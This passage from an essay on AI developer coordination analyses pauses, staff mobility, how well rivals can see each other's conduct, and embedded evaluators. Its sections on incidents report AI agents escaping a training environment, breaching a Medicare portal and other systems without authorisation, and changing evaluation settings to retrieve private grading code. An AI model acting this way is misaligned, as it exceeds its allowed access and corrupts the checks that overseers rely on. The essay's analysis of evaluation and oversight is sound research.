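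Mowshowitz (2026) raises a good objection to this strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company trying to lead on both safety and capability encourages its rivals to race on capability as well. He also suspects that some recruits mention a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is. The mechanism might therefore spread evaluators or safety reports, which make a company more attractive to staff, but not a slower pace, which might make it less attractive.

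### Slowing down alone

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models about ten days after the endorsements. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it was more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

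On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described the September pause. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and reports that an agent's escape from its training environment had prompted it.

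OpenAI's second pause came just after the four leaders' agreement, so OpenAI may have been keeping to it. But the company had reacted in much the same way to the July break-in, before anyone endorsed Amodei's essay, and both times it gave its own agents' behaviour as the reason. The endorsements may have made the second pause easier to justify to investors and staff, but the case that OpenAI would not have paused without them is weaker.

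Earlier on 30 November, Amodei had disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Nolan, Anthropic might extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than a hundred others, including several senior leaders.

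StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month gap. The diamond dealers' arbitrators never asked for so large a sacrifice from a member who meant to stay in the trade.

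But the size of the sacrifice depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. One commenter on the forum wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the pause on later stages of training, which it might have done anyway. Another thought a fake pause would be an egregious breach and that an employee would expose it. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much commercial damage.

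Developers also commonly delay models for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta postponed the largest version of its Llama 4 model in 2025 because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Musk first promised xAI's Grok 5 for the end of 2025, then moved it to 2026. Google reportedly put off launch events for its first Gemini model in late 2023 because the model handled some non-English questions badly. An outsider who saw only the dates could not tell whether a developer was delaying a model for safety or having trouble building it.

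Anthropic's delay came close enough to OpenAI's in the autumn that the two companies may have been tacitly taking turns, but Amodei gave no sign that Anthropic was repaying OpenAI's restraint. It would take a change of course to settle the question. If Anthropic resumed early because a rival had sped up, or waited longer because a rival was also waiting, that would be evidence that its restraint depended on others. The delay also could not work as a first move in an assurance game until Anthropic's rivals heard about it.

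Anthropic also announced a small experiment with a rule that other developers could copy. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the industry to accept a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

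As a rough calculation, suppose each model takes 90 days to build with the help of the one before, and that no useful work can happen during the wait. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and cut the pace by about 13 per cent. A wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it by 40 to 50 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could continue to use the older model. Anthropic has therefore accepted on its own the wait that slows it less, and asked for the longer wait only if it applies to its competitors too.

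OpenAI's statement asks for a shared rule as well. It proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with each developer having to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes the next threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

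(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. A number like this could make a breach much easier to identify than a phrase like "unchecked progress" does. But scores are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text in the same way. Later training can also make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

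Constantin points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. OpenAI was still proposing an agreement among the laboratories eleven weeks after the September endorsements.

### Releases after the endorsements

Developers kept releasing new models in the meantime. The testing company Artificial Analysis said Google was accelerating its releases in November 2026. Gemini 4 Neon, released on the 18th, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that month and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model. OpenAI had replaced the model it shelved in September with a newer one within about two months.

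The September endorsements contained no rule against releasing models, so the later releases were not clearly defection. Developers had probably done much of the training before September, and several small releases do not necessarily mean faster progress than one large one. A company could also argue that each model had passed its own tests.

The same vagueness protected everyone from being sanctioned. Hassabis had endorsed pacing and his company had then released models faster, but a rival that accused him of breaking a promise would have struggled to say which one. If the rival had punished Google by refusing to share safety research, the refusal would have looked like an unprovoked attack.

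The disclosed pauses came from only two of the four companies whose leaders had endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies had been following a common norm, we would expect more matching pauses or more complaints about their absence.

### The cryptography disclosures

Developers have coordinated more closely over what to publish. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

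The statement followed a confusing week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on Monday Anthropic described a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported on Saturday, which do not affect those standards. On Wednesday the National Security Agency urged everyone to move to the newer standards faster. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in a joint statement. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week as investors tried to work out how serious the danger was.

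The two companies had a recognisable rule to follow. Security researchers have long told those who can repair a flaw before publishing the details, so neither company had to invent a standard or guess what the other meant by it. Each also had some reason to care what the other did, because one company's silence would have achieved little if the other had published its method. Nobody is known to have broken the rule, so there was no sanction to observe.

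But the temptation to publish was weak. Publishing might have brought some scientific prestige, but the two companies use the same cryptography as everybody else and are hurrying to replace it in their own systems by the first half of 2027. Their position was closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and government officials were there to help them coordinate. Caputo and colleagues quote the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who reminded the companies of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments they had signed with the president in September.

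The two companies did not agree to stop looking for such weaknesses. They say the research gives defenders time, and argue that slowing it would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A company gave up very little business by keeping an attack secret, but might lose its place at the frontier if it kept to a limit on training.

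## Staff movement and social ties between AI companies

Whaling captains who sailed for rival owners could keep order partly because many of them came from the same few ports. Frontier AI researchers are also a small community, and many have worked for more than one of the leading companies, so they might form a close-knit group even if their employers don't. To meet Ellickson's definition, they would need credible ways to sanction one another and good information about one another's conduct. They would also need influence over their companies, because a researcher can't decide the pace of training the way a captain could decide to give up a whale.

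### Former colleagues

Several leading developers have founders in common. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015. Musk later left and started xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, also helped found OpenAI and worked at Anthropic in between.

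The best current figures on staff movement come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that, of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, or about three in five in total. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem".

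California law makes it easier for staff to move between AI companies. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving, and California has refused to enforce most of these clauses since 1872. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can usually resign on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. English courts will enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable, so DeepMind's staff in London may have to wait before joining a rival.

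Staff movement between the companies has been very uneven. Fortune (2025) cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic therefore probably has many more people who know how OpenAI and DeepMind work than either of those companies has who know how Anthropic works.

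Rapid growth also means that many colleagues barely know each other. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year, and OpenAI's by 97 per cent. At those rates, at least 60 per cent of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and about half of OpenAI's, joined within the past year, whereas the ranchers of Shasta County had been neighbours for much longer.

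Dixit's formula for common acquaintances suggests that the senior researchers are more likely to form a close-knit group than the whole workforce is. If each of the 20,900 people knew fifty others, chosen at random, any two of them would have an 11 per cent chance of sharing an acquaintance. Among 500 senior researchers who each knew fifty of the others, the chance would be over 99 per cent. The figure of fifty is invented, and real acquaintances cluster by team and city, but news could clearly travel much faster among the senior researchers.

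### Hiring as a sanction

A bad reputation may make it harder for a company to hire, which is a serious threat in this industry. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

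Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, which makes this sanction more precise. A company that loses a candidate without hearing why can't tell whether the reason was safety, pay or the office. If several candidates name the same practice, it knows what to change. Hiring also avoids much of the second-order problem, because a researcher who prefers to work somewhere careful punishes the careless company by taking the job they wanted anyway.

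Curi gives some evidence that companies respond to their researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI says what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. Executives were also facing a political backlash, so it is hard to tell how much the staff's views mattered.

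The reasons people give for changing jobs are less encouraging. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. None of these reasons concerns safety. Axios reports that Amodei has worried that recruits come to Anthropic for the money.

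In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which provided a rough test of the sanction. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese report on Google's losses. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, joined in June, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues came soon after. Other people may have turned Anthropic down without saying so, but the company could still hire some of the most sought-after people in the field.

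One explanation is that recruits compare companies. A researcher who disliked Anthropic's decision might still have thought its rivals were worse. A company can therefore lose recruits if its standards fall below its rivals', but if all the companies lower their standards together, none of them need lose any. An agreement to slow down would need safeguards against such a joint decline.

### What people can tell a new employer

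When whaling crews met at sea, they exchanged news of how other captains had behaved. A researcher who changes jobs can similarly describe whether managers at the old company listened to warnings. Such accounts might correct exaggerated fears as well as expose misconduct. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", which could help justify pushing ahead. If developers are in an assurance game, people who know both sides could make restraint easier by calming such fears. But Anthropic already had many former OpenAI staff when Coxon formed this impression, so personal knowledge had not been enough to remove the distrust.

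Musk and Altman also know each other well, and Musk has sued OpenAI over its move away from its original non-profit structure. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction. Musk still endorsed Amodei's essay in September, but a feud makes it more likely that one leader will mistake another's innocent error for cheating.

Confidentiality agreements limit what people can pass on. A researcher may be free to call a former employer careless, but usually can't describe the unreleased model or the secret training run that would prove it. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened in its exit papers that they could lose their vested shares if they refused. It dropped these terms after the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed them in Vox.

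Lawsuits give companies another reason to discourage talk. xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that it said a departing engineer had taken. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Apple is also suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. Axios reports that Apple accuses OpenAI of using internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. A careful company will tell recruits to keep their old employer's secrets to themselves, including any that would reveal a broken safety promise.

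On 1 October, OpenAI also punished current staff, firing three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The company said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. What they shared isn't public, so we can't tell whether the firings suppressed a warning or protected dangerous information. Either way, other employees now have more reason to keep quiet.

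Researchers therefore meet Ellickson's information condition only partly. They can learn which companies have a careless culture, and perhaps which managers to avoid. But to police a limit on training, they would need to know the size and start date of a rival's latest run, and companies guard those facts closely.

### Acting together across companies

Staff at several companies can also put pressure on all of them at once. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories. They wrote that the world had no means of slowing every company and country together. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development here means that AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.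 They did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* counts the signatures on the first day, using staff numbers from LinkedIn to calculate percentages. By then, 546 people had signed from Anthropic (9.8 per cent of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9 per cent). Senior researchers were much better represented than these percentages suggest, but SpaceX was conspicuously absent.

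Schulman signed partly to help make it common knowledge that coordination might be needed, so that everyone would know it and know that the others knew it too. If developers face something like a stag hunt, a public list of names could reduce their doubts about one another. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The statement was a weak test of the staff's power over their employers, because the employers agreed with it. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The signatories asked a government to build the tools for slowing down, and nobody threatened to stop work if the request failed.

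Staff at Google and OpenAI took a harder position earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Google and OpenAI were said to be negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The employees urged their companies to resist the military's pressure, under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided". They were asking their employers to give up business that a competitor's refusal had made available, which is close to third-party enforcement. But they had only a letter, which stated no penalty for a company that ignored it.

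The clearest case of staff making a real threat to leave came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within days. Researchers and engineers can evidently force a frontier developer to change course if nearly all of them are willing to go and another company will take them. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman, because his dismissal had put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. Nobody has organised a comparable threat to make a company slow down.

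### Leaving in protest

A single resignation does much less damage, but it can attract wide attention. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He had been at the company for four months, and by leaving he gave up shares that would have started to vest two months later.

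Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic supported him in public. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He says Anthropic is trying its best but doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

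Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have encouraged him, but he had already supported the July statement and may have been working on the essay for some time. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to later if the race continued. Rivals therefore heard a frightening opinion from inside Anthropic, but no report that it had broken any rule.

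David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach guarantees periodic failures that grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

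Five days later, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged other employees to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their aim of shipping the next model. He invites people to join groups such as his non-profit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. If enough skilled people did so, the companies would lose some of their ability to race.

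Bengio accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, which is also the best argument for staying. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, explains that when an organisation gets worse, the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would also have complained most effectively. Coxon's warning was more credible because people like Hubinger were still at Anthropic to confirm it. If they all left, the next person to give a warning might have nobody inside to confirm it.

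OpenAI has already lost many likely objectors. About 30 of its employees had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but only about 16 remained by August 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Fortune (2024). He thought people were giving up individually, without coordinating. Scattered departures like these weaken the opposition inside a company without disrupting it as much as a mass walkout would.

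Shares also make protest expensive for employees who haven't worked long enough to own them outright. OpenAI has offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, and more share-based pay than its competitors. It has also let new employees own their shares sooner, which should make leaving easier. But people who own shares still lose money if their criticism lowers the price. Someone who changes companies may end up with shares in both, as Coxon would have if he had stayed at Anthropic for two more months. That could reduce the rivalry a little, since people with shares in both would lose less if one company let the other get ahead.

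### Mobility and the race

People who carry news between companies also carry technical knowledge. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers took what they had learned from one employer to the next. This exchange of knowledge is good for innovation, but it can speed up a race that the same people would like to slow down.

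In 2025 DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive research papers so that competitors could not benefit from them. A researcher who leaves for a competitor may take much of the same knowledge with them long before the six months are over. Some researchers start new companies instead, and each well-funded one is another company that an agreement has to include. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding.

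Staff movement might also make restraint easier in one respect. If rivals can soon hire people who know how a breakthrough works, the company that made it has less hope of getting permanently beyond their reach, and the Foole's stronger case depends on that hope. This protection would disappear if AI systems did most of the research and few people understood the results well enough to take them elsewhere.

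Slowing down may also cause a company to lose staff. Axios reports that top researchers care about computing power and influence over what gets built, and a company that trains fewer large models has less of both to offer. If those researchers left for a faster rival, their departure would punish the company for restraint, whereas staff departures are supposed to punish carelessness. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining until January could be an early test, since it leaves the staff its competitors would most like to hire with the least to do.

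## What developers can see of each other's conduct

A rancher in Shasta County could see a neighbour's bull in his own pasture. If AI developers agreed to slow down, the most serious breaches would take place on the violator's own computers, where its rivals could not see them as easily.

| | What a rival can see | What a rival can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Released models, which anyone can pay to test | Unreleased models and how staff use them |
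| Safety | Published safety reports | Tests the company skipped or cut short |
| Computing power | Large data centres, through satellite images and building permits | How much of that power goes into training |
| Research | Papers, job advertisements and staff moves | The size and timing of training runs, and how much of the research AI does |

From above, a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Released models reveal more, but they can mislead observers about a company's pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Data on Anthropic's unreleased models made that reading untenable.

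Outsiders can also estimate a company's pace from figures it chooses to publish. Anthropic disclosed that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, used a similar Anthropic figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he had to assume that the new code was as good as the old. A company that wanted to hide its pace could stop publishing such figures.

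### How delay weakens retaliation

The basic threshold for permanent retaliation assumes that the other players discover a breach after one round. Suppose a defector can hide it for *k* rounds instead. The others go on cooperating, so the defector gets *T* in each of those rounds, and then *P* in every round after they find out. Cooperating is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T*(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ*P*/(1 − δ).

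Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3 and 1), the right-hand side is 0.5, and the required discount factor rises with the delay:

| Rounds before punishment starts (*k*) | Discount factor required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

If a round is a month, a six-month delay requires only that a company value a payoff six months away at half or more of the same payoff today, and most large companies do. Delay does much more damage when the temptation is large. If *T* were 50, a six-month delay would require a monthly discount factor of about 0.993. A company that discounted the future only because the relationship might end would then have to believe that the chance of it ending was less than 1 per cent a month.

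The formula assumes that rivals always discover a breach after exactly *k* rounds. If they had a one-in-six chance of discovering it in each round, the threshold would be 0.86, slightly below the figure for a fixed delay of six. The formula also assumes that hidden defection brings the same gain each round and no lasting advantage. This second assumption is less realistic for AI, because a developer that trained in secret for six months would still have the better model when its rivals found out, and could use it to speed up its next round of research. Delayed discovery is therefore probably a bigger problem among AI developers than the table suggests.

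### Incidents that came out late

Several recent incidents suggest roughly how long the delay might be. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November report in Information Age.

OpenAI says that in another case, on 19 July, five agents built on the work of other agents to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Four months later, on 19 November, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the extent of the incident had only just become known.

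Neither incident broke an agreement about the pace of development, and a company may take months to disclose something because it is still investigating. But the Medicare breach had a victim outside OpenAI, which gave somebody else a chance to notice it. A secret training run would have no outside victim, so it might stay hidden longer.

Sometimes a developer doesn't know what its own agents have done, so it can't warn its rivals. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, counts a new case of agents exceeding their instructions every week or two from late August. The report links to one account of agents that reached the open internet and another of agents that posted 53 user images online, both without OpenAI's knowledge. If a company's agents started a forbidden experiment on their own, the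 company could truthfully say it didn't know, and rivals would have to decide whether to punish it anyway.

### An outside estimate of Anthropic's speed

The most detailed outside look at a frontier developer's pace so far comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley non-profit. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei published his call to slow down while METR was still gathering the evidence.

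METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on staffing, AI use, the computing power used for training, and the test scores of released and unreleased models. The main estimate is based on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

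The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

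Calling this defection would be unfair, because no agreement limited Anthropic's speed and Amodei had given the industry's acceleration, including Anthropic's, as his first reason for slowing down. Still, people outside the company had little idea how large the speed-up was. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

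The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was less worrying than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version put the acceleration from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

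The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A rival that had promised to slow down when Anthropic reached the threshold could not have told from the public report whether that had happened.

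Even METR's access might not have settled an accusation of cheating. If the developers had agreed to improve their models no more than 1.5 times as fast as before, Anthropic's accusers could have cited METR's main estimate of 1.9 as evidence of a breach. Anthropic could have replied with METR's figure of 1.4, which is within the limit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR began its work before Anthropic had announced formal terms for embedded evaluators. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. On 15 October Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to Сизов, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

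Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models, and METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that under earlier terms the company could have blocked their review or cut any part of it, although it made no cuts.

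OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participating organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. These initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they may not show how fast OpenAI is progressing.

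The access is narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so a rival worried about what OpenAI does with unreleased models won't see the results most useful to it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

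Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a larger project, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the six must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance.

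Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

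An evaluator also has to be willing to publish bad news. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who wrote that many safety groups privately agreed with the November statement criticising Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it.

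METR's conduct so far is fairly reassuring. It takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Six months later, METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic shortly before the company went public. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's evaluators have access because the company agreed to it, whereas a bank can't refuse government examiners.

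### What reaches a rival

Embedded evaluators can learn a great deal about a developer without its rivals learning much. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. It does not promise the same for competitors, and it cites information about compute and training as examples of what it can't share publicly.

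According to METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what it had left out. Rival developers could therefore read the conclusions but had to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind them.

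There is a good argument for these redactions, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would also help OpenAI or Google speed up theirs, which might shorten the time available for safety work. But a company with an embarrassing secret could give the same reason, which is why METR's right to comment on redactions is valuable. Sharing secrets with evaluators also carries a risk, because every company that gives METR access makes METR a more attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in May attackers had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. The attackers failed, but METR called it a near miss.

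In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra says competitors find it legally and socially hard to share details in private, so they learn about each other mainly from public documents. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' safety reports, but the reports rarely give enough detail to copy a method. Publishing the evidence also lets other scientists judge whether the evaluator did a good job.

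Punishing a company for cheating requires less information than copying its safety method. As with Kandori's labels, a rival needs to know only whether the other company cheated. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company only whether the other had kept to a limit. This would work only if the limit were clearly defined. Cotra thinks the safety claims companies now make are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should first produce more basic evidence about the risks.

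### Checking a training run without revealing it

Researchers have proposed ways to make at least one kind of claim definite. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes how an inspector could check that a developer had declared its large training runs honestly. Slightly simplified, the process has three steps:

1. While a model is training, the chips regularly record a fingerprint of its weights. This is a short number that reveals almost nothing about the weights but would change if anyone altered them.
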